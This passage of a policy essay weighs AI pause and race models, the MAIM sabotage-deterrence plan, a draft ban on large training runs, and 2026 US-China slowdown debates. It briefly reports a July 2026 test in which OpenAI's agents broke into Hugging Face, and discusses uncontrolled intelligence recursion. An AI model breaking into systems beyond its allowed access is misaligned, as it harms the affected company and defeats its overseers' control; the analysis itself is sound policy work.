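The paper sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, citing surveys of AI researchers. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning safely if both pause. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises, but so does the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. Count a safe win as 1 and a safe loss as 0. The table shows how many times worse than a win is good a catastrophe must be before the country prefers to pause:

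| | Racing raises the chance of winning to 60% | Racing raises it to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **2% chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe** | 7.3 | 17.8 |
| **15% chance** | 0.1 | 1.5 |

With a 15% risk and a small advantage from racing, the prospect of even a modest disaster is enough to make a country pause. If the risk is 2%, close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for AI catastrophe, and racing brings a large advantage, a country will pause only to avoid something close to ruin. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a compromise among surveys that asked different questions.

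*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, players race to build AGI however large the catastrophe would be, because coming second is so damaging. The two papers' conclusions can both hold, because a shared catastrophe restrains a country only if its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival is certain to build the same dangerous system, a country that pauses faces the same disaster and also loses the race, so the size of the disaster makes no difference to its choice. Whether one country's pause would reduce the danger is partly a question for AI researchers, who can estimate how much risk a second project adds.

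Competition between companies can work differently again. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. They also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, agree that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but show that it can also make them wait while their rivals do the risky experiments. A pause among American laboratories may therefore need different rules from a pause between governments.

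### Who supplies the numbers

Game theorists can work out what follows from a set of payoffs, but they have no special knowledge of what the payoffs are. AI researchers have to supply several of them, because they know most about how much speed a laboratory loses by being careful, how likely a rushed system is to cause a disaster and how soon a rival could copy a breakthrough. Security specialists know more about how much one government minds another's success, what an inspection would expose and how states respond to cheating. Estimating the value of a lead requires both groups.

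Advice from one field can be wrong because it relies on a mistaken estimate from the other. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid AI progress could needlessly increase risk, and noted that experts believed human-level AI was still decades away. AI experts have repeatedly underestimated progress since then, so a government that relied on this estimate might have thought the race less decisive than it was.

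A sceptic can fairly object that models like these can be used to support almost any policy, depending on the inputs. Roussel and his co-authors can get a race or a ban from the same equations, and nobody has measured inputs such as enmity and decisiveness. Emery-Xu and his co-authors admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggest judging it from how confident people sound about progress. A few excited speeches could then change the assessment of a race from safe to dangerous.

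The models are still useful because people who use them have to state their inputs, which others can then dispute one at a time, as happened with the missile calculations in the Safeguard debate. A model can also refute a sweeping claim without any measurements. The claims that racing is always in a country's interest and that openness always makes a race safer are each wrong if there are plausible payoffs for which they don't hold.

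Some results also hold under large changes in the inputs. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu or Stafford and their co-authors. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Emery-Xu's model extends Armstrong's and Trager co-wrote the Emery-Xu and Stafford papers. It also doesn't settle whether a legislator should support a pause, because that depends on the inputs people dispute most.

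## Two 2025 plans that join AI research to deterrence and arms control

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma stop racing only if something changes their payoffs. In 2025, two groups that included AI researchers proposed ways to change those payoffs. One group wants states to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, and the other wants a ban backed by inspections. Security specialists have criticised the sabotage plan in detail, so it is a useful example of AI researchers writing security policy.

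Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the sabotage plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Of the three, only Dan Hendrycks is an AI researcher in the strict sense. He works on machine learning and directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and spent years advising the US government on defence. Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data.

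### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Rivals wouldn't trust its promises, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, destroy data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to seize a monopoly. This arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

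On this view, states already have reasons to sabotage each other, and the plan is meant to make their behaviour more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how their responses would escalate. They would build data centres away from cities and agree on ways to check that a project is harmless. The clearest trigger for an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Such a recursion might turn a small lead into a decisive one, or produce an AI that nobody controls.

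The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first. Mazarr, who works at RAND, a research organisation with a long history in defence, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept the difference and say they drew the parallel to help readers understand. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison. This answers critics who say that MAIM doesn't meet the conditions for nuclear deterrence, but it also means that 80 years without nuclear war are little evidence that MAIM would work.

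States could use the threat behind MAIM to enforce a pause, although MAIM itself isn't one. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

### What the security specialists object to

#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that the threat is credible. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. They add that most laboratories have poor security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

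This dispute is about facts, some about AI and some about what states can do. Both sides may be right, because ruining one training run is much easier than crippling a whole industry.

The RAND critics also argue that a credible threat might still fail, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. A little algebra shows when this matters. Let W be the value of winning, p the chance that sabotage succeeds, and L any harm that sabotage does beyond ending the project. Giving up is worth zero, and racing is worth

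(1 − p)W − pL

so the threat deters only if

L > (1 − p)W / p

With invented values of 10 for W and 0.8 for p, L has to be more than 2.5. If p is 0.95, L only has to be more than about 0.5. But if L is zero, a state that cares only about winning will race whenever sabotage might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research even if nobody attacked. They also think threats could push it towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest aim, which is to delay a bid for dominance rather than prevent it. How a government weighs such losses depends on how states behave, while p also depends on engineering.

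#### Whether rivals could see enough

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks the plan's main weakness is that states can't observe each other's progress well enough. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons, the first three about AI and the last about states. Counting chips and data centres misses better algorithms, such as those behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it. The work is spread across many laboratories in many places. And a state that spies to monitor a rival may also steal its methods, which makes the race worse.

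False alarms are a serious danger here because real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, a rival is starting a dangerous recursion in 50 of every 1,000 suspicious situations, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones. They would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project. If inspections cut false alarms to 1% of harmless cases, about four in five alarms would be correct. Overconfidence of the kind Friedman found among security officials would make mistaken attacks more likely.

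Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan includes better transparency. They are right about races, but a government that has promised to attack dangerous projects depends more on accurate intelligence than one that hasn't. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". To Hendrycks's credit, *AI Frontiers*, which he edits, published Arnold's criticism.

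#### Where the threshold lies

Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a threshold and argue that vague threats can also work. For example, American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe the attack would have to be.

Not all the specialists demand precision either. In one of five essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller thinks an explicit threshold makes a threat more credible but also lets a rival go right up to it safely. Both effects depend on how governments respond to threats.

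Whether a recursion would be a usable threshold is mostly a question about AI. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the draft ban, argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither claim rests on direct evidence. The threshold could also be hard to recognise, because AI may take over research gradually and a spy would have to judge whether people were still in charge.

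#### Who did it

Deterrence by retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked. Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is very hard to deter. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise similar doubts about MAIM (Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the prospect of losing a project is discouraging no matter who might destroy it.

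That reply conflicts with another part of their plan, which is to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival thinks a software bug ruined its training run, it won't get the warning, and if it blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against that country. Tracing an attack is a technical problem, but predicting what a government will do when it isn't sure whether it was attacked, or by whom, requires knowledge of how states behave.

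#### Whether sabotage is self-defence

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that sabotaging its project can be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments grasp the danger. Mueller explains that under current law, a war to forestall an imminent attack may be legal, but one to stop a rival from growing stronger usually isn't.

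Whether the law should change is a value judgement, and neither AI researchers nor strategists have special authority on how much violence a state should be allowed to use to avoid a danger that might never arise.

### How much superintelligence would change

All sides in these disputes assume that superintelligence would give its owner something like total power. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in another of the essays. He argues that a state could never rehearse a disarming attack on a nuclear rival under real conditions, and that the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. He concludes that the United States and China could still deter each other, so there is less reason to take extreme measures for fear that China will build superintelligence first.

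Fearon's argument matters for a pause as well as for sabotage. If a Chinese lead couldn't overcome American nuclear weapons, rivals who ignored a pause would add less risk (b in the formula), and an American pause would be less risky. But the argument is about what one state can do to another, so it gives no reason to worry less about an AI that no state controls.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also disperse and protect its data centres and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict over AI by making the industry more resilient.

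The specialists' alternatives depend on forecasts about AI at least as much as MAIM does. Mazarr thinks true superintelligence will probably require new methods beyond today's language models. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, expects AI to manage most economically valuable computer work by 2027. A legislator who accepts Mazarr's strategy because of his expertise in deterrence also accepts his view of AI, a subject on which Mazarr has no comparable expertise.

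In a footnote, Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI might seize military systems and start wars as unlikely in the near term and avoidable. That possibility is the main question for people who want a pause because they fear losing control of AI. Mazarr does include such accidents among the dangers and lists alignment and control among his remedies.

The RAND initiative behind the essays takes money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on the dangers of AI, so this scepticism is hard to blame on funders who don't care about AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.

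### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the other plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that might last decades. An Executive Council would run the halt, with only those two countries as members at first.

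The draft limits AI by the amount of computing that goes into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict and go far beyond what the 2023 letter asked for. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Both models predate the draft, which would let people keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale.

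The limits on computing would gradually become less effective, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model each year with the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check. This ban would be harder to verify than the limits on computing, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily see what researchers are working on.

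#### Finding and watching the chips

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

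If we assume that an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ ban, but only about two weeks to reach the 10²² level at which monitoring begins. Small unmonitored sites could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, costing about $31 million at the same price, could reach the ban in a little over three weeks. The inspectors' hardest job would be to make sure that no such cluster existed.

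Most of the tools have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice "challenge inspections" of each other, and international inspectors have kept accounts of nuclear material for decades. But no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the existence of such a right is weak evidence that governments would use it.

#### What the draft assumes about governments

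Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction the rest. If necessary, the coalition would suppress other countries' AI development. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only those two countries might last a couple of years.

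The estimates of catching up are mainly claims about AI, but the expectation that other countries will join once they understand the danger is a claim about how states behave. It resembles the Franck group's belief that fear of the bomb would make the Soviet Union want an agreement. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about the present, since they admit that governments lack the political will for their plan.

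They also make the value judgement that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They support it by comparing AI with nuclear power, where regulators demand precautions against far less likely and less deadly accidents. Many people would agree that 10% is too high but could still disagree about whether avoiding that risk is worth losing decades of medical progress, or about how much power to give the states that enforce the ban. The draft acknowledges both drawbacks and treats them as acceptable.

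### What arms-control specialists say about verification

No arms-control specialist appears to have published a detailed assessment of this draft. But two months before it came out, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that limits on AI are so difficult because AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems look alike, and both are deeply embedded in the economy, so a state can hide military work behind civilian work. Inspectors thorough enough to catch this would also learn industrial and military secrets.

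The draft bans all large training runs, whatever they are for, so inspectors needn't tell a military model from a civilian one. This avoids much of the first difficulty, which comes from the similarity between civilian and military AI systems. The second difficulty, the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, remains because inspectors would need continuing physical access to data centres, and it depends on how much exposure governments will tolerate rather than on a property of AI. A state would have to give up new civilian models as well as military ones, which makes signing less attractive.

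Vaynman and Volpe instead want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring separate hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. A cartel is probably easier to negotiate than a ban, but it addresses a different danger, because two countries could follow all its rules and still train a superintelligence that neither could control.

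#### Agreeing on a goal before the terms

Some supporters of an AI treaty think critics worry too much about exact terms, because states that share a clear goal can work out the rules during negotiations and revise them later. Governments never adopted a single plan for controlling nuclear weapons. The American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and a Soviet counterproposal both failed. Governments later agreed on test bans, non-proliferation and missile limits one at a time. Talks on a pandemic treaty began in 2021 without a shared idea of its purpose and produced an agreement that leaves each country in charge of its own health policy.

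This argument is a good reply to anyone who refuses to start talks until the technical details are settled. It also implies that the detailed limits in Scher and colleagues' draft will probably not survive negotiation. But the Baruch Plan doesn't support the argument well, because both superpowers said they wanted to prevent atomic war and still couldn't agree on inspections or on who should disarm first. Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspections and secrecy explains how this can happen.

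The legal form matters too. Under American law a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though people often use the word for any such plan. A president can make some international agreements alone, and the next president can usually abandon them just as easily. A Chinese negotiator would want to know which kind was on offer, and an expert on neural networks has no particular insight into that.

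### Proposals for joint work

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask AI researchers and security specialists to do the research together. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and presented their argument at a leading machine-learning conference. They address military AI rather than a pause, and they doubt that it is time for formal limits yet. For now they favour confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research.

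They describe MAIM as a prominent example of military AI arms control, which they define as diplomatic limits on dangerous military uses of AI. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, and secretly sabotaging a rival's data centre is not diplomacy. If the two professions use "arms control" for both diplomatic limits and sabotage, they can easily think, wrongly, that they agree.

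Their best example of joint work comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which looked from the outside just like the permitted SS-25. Scientists built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, without much disruption to the missile crews. This work drew on diplomats' knowledge of what the Soviet Union would allow near its missiles and physicists' knowledge of what they could measure there.

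Fujimoto and Benz say that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can't yet examine a model's inner workings and convince other experts that it is harmless. This technical gap matters for a treaty that allowed only safe models, which would need such an instrument. A ban on large training runs would not need one, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

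## The 2026 slowdown proposals and the Trump-Xi summit

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike the institute that drafted the 2025 ban, the signatories build AI models. Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Less than two weeks later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their meeting was a small test of what AI leaders and policy specialists expected from the two governments.

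### What the developers asked for

The employees warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors, but did not specify how to pace it. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

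The employees hardly trespassed by Ballantyne's standard, because they described a danger they know from their own work and left the diplomacy to the government. But they told legislators nothing about whether China would cooperate.

Amodei was more specific. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes a plan with three parts: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination across the world. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports which agreements with rival governments he considers possible, from the easiest to the hardest:

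- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons
- tests of new models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which models develop better versions of themselves on their own

Amodei thinks slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". His work qualifies him to judge how much the extra time might improve safety. But how much advantage America would lose also depends on what China does in the meantime. His ranking of the three agreements is likewise a forecast of how governments will behave.

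### How policy specialists answered

#### Governments would not commit

In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group that has worked on digital policy for two decades, had already rejected a pause in response to an earlier post in which Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow down. The group argues that every government and every computer firm would have to take part, that rival states wouldn't let foreigners inspect their best systems, and that each state would gain by breaking the agreement. It adds that even if inspectors caught a violation, nobody could force a large, powerful state to comply.

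That last step goes too far, because in Coe and Vaynman's model the fear of losing a reward can make a country keep an agreement. The United States and China could each threaten to resume training if the other cheated. The threat would be weak, though, if the cheater could gain a decisive lead before the other side restarted.

The group's own experience is a better argument. It once tried to promote a neutral international organisation that would work out who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what the organisation should do, but rival states wouldn't commit to it. AI researchers who think a lack of verification technology is the main obstacle to a pause should take this seriously, although governments did accept intrusive inspections of their nuclear missiles in 1987.

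The Internet Governance Project also identifies worldwide surveillance of computing as a harm, which the formula for the value of a pause omits. It recalls that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. Readers who share this worry should use a higher value for c, which represents the downsides of the pause.

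The group is less convincing about AI itself. It notes that humanity has survived the three years since the 2023 pause letter, but someone who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% would also have expected that.

#### China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement with China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, published the article. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They compare this with Germany's conduct after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. They add that because China is behind in AI, it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader.

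The difference between the legal systems is a real problem, since an American laboratory that cheated would have far more to fear from courts and whistleblowers than a Chinese one would. But the difference is better evidence of how likely America is to comply than of how likely China is to cheat, and Dodge and Hochberg give no probability that China would cheat.

They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. This objection is strong against rules about how people use AI but weaker against limits on training, which inspectors would check by counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights, talent or electricity. They would rather hold China back by controlling its access to equipment such as chip-making tools,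 but those controls also require finding out where the equipment goes.

According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the argument about verification, and its ideas came from a conversation between one of the authors and Claude. Dodge and Hochberg edited the text and disclosed Claude's role, but a novice who counts the article as two security specialists' judgement of verification is partly counting an AI model's output.

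Other reporting complicates Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China badly wants arms control for AI. According to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, China has long resisted bilateral talks with America in areas where it thinks it is behind, and it suspects that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead. Both accounts could be true if China wants global rules that it helps to write but not a deal with Washington. In that case, though, China wouldn't be eager to sign the kind of agreement that Dodge and Hochberg warn against.

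#### Talks should produce nothing binding

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took a middle position before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China about AI without signing a binding agreement, and cites two historical cases in support.

In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street says both agreements failed because compliance was hard to verify and defecting carried few consequences.

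Verification problems don't explain the naval treaty's collapse, because Japan left openly. R Street itself says the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, much longer than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make AI far safer. An AI agreement could therefore achieve its purpose even if it collapsed after ten years. The biological weapons convention is a more worrying case, but it had no system of inspections, so it is at least as good an argument for insisting on inspections as for refusing to sign.

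R Street would answer that inspectors have nothing to measure, since a model's parameter count doesn't track its capability and AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The 2025 draft ban uses computing power, which is a closer but imperfect equivalent.

#### Talks about losing control are worthwhile

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wanted American and Chinese officials to discuss in September how to pace AI development. It argues that the two governments don't have to trust each other if each sees the danger to itself. The Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten that. Chinese leaders probably fear American laboratories more than their own, so they should want to know what Washington is doing about them.

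The think tank recommends starting with a technical briefing on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the think tank CSET, who says that honestly showing China what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence China". If she's right, sharing that evidence is one way to raise q, the chance of compliance.

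It also proposes that both countries publish their research on alignment and control, and suggests that America might gain from doing so alone, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their own models safer. Publishing alone is attractive because it doesn't depend on China keeping a promise. But the claim that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage is doubtful, since methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product.

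In late August, Chinese state television had set two conditions for talks. America had to separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and any rules had to bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress thinks the Trump administration had already mostly met the second condition by restricting releases of American models but not Chinese ones.

#### No common view

A legislator who deferred to policy specialists would have had to choose among these answers, which conflict even on whether verification is the main obstacle.

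Connor Martin, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to help run the US Treasury's committee on foreign investment. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he argues that competing incentives within the industry would make a slowdown unlikely whatever China did. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, was more sympathetic. He suggested in the Los Angeles Times that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it avoids crashes.

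On 11 September, a panel at a China policy event at Johns Hopkins University discussed what AI governance demands. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the moderator began by asking the speakers to set China aside for a moment. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that Americans need to know more about how companies develop and finance AI. Knowing who pays for AI would help voters, but they couldn't learn from it how China would respond to a slowdown.

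### What China would do if America slowed down

Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Many people share his assumption that China would keep advancing at the same speed and eventually take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tested this assumption by estimating how much Chinese progress depends on American progress.

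#### The gap between the two countries

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, measured by release date. ChinaTalk starts from this finding and asks how large the gap would be if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones.

For this it uses estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should give America a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

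ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", which comes from cycling, where riders save energy by following someone else. Chinese companies can draft by distilling American models, copying published techniques, buying training data more cheaply a few months after American laboratories did, or obtaining stolen secrets. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

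These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce and estimates that the true gap is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often wait months to release their best models.

The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power, not one-sixteenth. The figures may not be comparable, since one covers whole countries and the other covers leading laboratories. But if America's advantage were only seven to one, the same method would give a lead of about nine months from computing power, and drafting would explain only about two months. China would then depend much less on American progress than ChinaTalk argues.

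#### Restricting computing power

ChinaTalk considers two ways for America to slow down. One is to restrict what companies use to make progress, such as computing power or AI systems that do AI research. ChinaTalk expects that America would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each improvement in AI takes a multiple of the computing power of the last one.

A simplified calculation from the same figures shows why. An advantage of 16 to one is four doublings. If it produces a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and halving America's computing power would cost America that much. The result also depends on how drafting works when the gap shrinks:

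| American advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

Under either assumption, America stays ahead after giving up half of its computing power. If it gives up three-quarters, it may lose its lead. The last column is probably closer to the truth, because Chinese companies have less to copy when they are nearly level. The calculation ignores differences in talent and assumes that China's computing power doesn't grow in response.

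#### Delaying releases

The other approach is to let companies keep building models but make them test new ones for longer before release. Capabilities would still grow at full speed inside the laboratories, so this isn't pacing, but ChinaTalk thinks US regulation is heading in this direction.

Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies hold their models back for six months longer. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. If drafting depended entirely on released models, China would go from seven months behind America's best unreleased models to 13 months behind, while the gap between the two countries' released models would stay at seven months.

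Once Chinese companies can gain nothing more from American releases, a longer delay doesn't slow them any further. In the same example, a 12-month delay would leave the released American models only about one month ahead. Drafting also doesn't depend entirely on releases, because spies and research gossip can carry information to China before a model goes on sale.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures keep working, China would fall further behind even without a slowdown, and delaying releases would add less to the American lead.

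ChinaTalk doubts they will be enough. Resellers give Chinese users access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding skill, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Coding may be the most dangerous skill to leak, since AI research is mostly software work.

#### What the estimates settle

ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, and that America could therefore regulate without an agreement with China. In the formula, this lowers b, the risk that a pause adds if rivals don't comply. With the first set of invented figures (r of 0.04, b of 0.02 and c of 0.01), a pause breaks even at a 50% chance of compliance, but if b is 0.005, it breaks even at 33%.

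Dodge and Hochberg agree with ChinaTalk that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. Yet they expect China to speed up while everyone else slows down. If Chinese companies depend on American models, slowing the development of those models should also slow China, at least for a while. To support their prediction, Dodge and Hochberg would have to show that China could replace what it now copies.

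China's response is only partly a matter for policy specialists, though critics of AI researchers usually leave it to them. The most useful numbers on it come from people who measure AI progress. A China scholar who has never studied distillation can't say how far Chinese companies would fall behind without American models to copy.

Xi's government might respond to an American slowdown by spending far more on chips, or it might take the slowdown as proof that the danger is real, and we can't predict which from the numbers. Chinese state media had already called Amodei's proposal a ploy to delay China's development. But Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models shouldn't improve themselves continuously without human involvement, and Amodei wants to limit something similar. People who study the Chinese government are best placed to judge which of these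 views would guide its policy.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where Seth Center led the State Department's delegation. According to the Hindustan Times, the talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical matters, while the Chinese wanted a broader discussion. Later that year the two governments declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they held no more official talks on AI until 2026.

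According to Center, China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" doesn't suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. American veterans of the talks say Chinese participants may repeat prepared points because they lack authority to negotiate. Several Chinese agencies also share responsibility for AI, so the Americans had trouble working out whom to negotiate with.

The R Street Institute thinks China greatly limited the substance of the talks by sending foreign ministry officials without technical backgrounds. These accounts are mainly American. China has often made easier access to chips a condition for discussing AI, so its officials might say that the Americans refused to discuss what mattered most to China.

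If R Street is right, the Chinese side sent the kind of expert whom critics of AI researchers want to hear from more, and the talks suffered from a lack of engineers. American officials seem to have drawn the same lesson, since their priority before the 2026 summit was a joint working group of officials with both technical expertise and authority to negotiate. But Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side. R Street had objected in advance that his department "has no business" setting technical norms for AI safety.

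### Predictions before the September summit

On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman told *Fortune* magazine that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI. "I don't think this is hard," he said. "This is like a one-page document."

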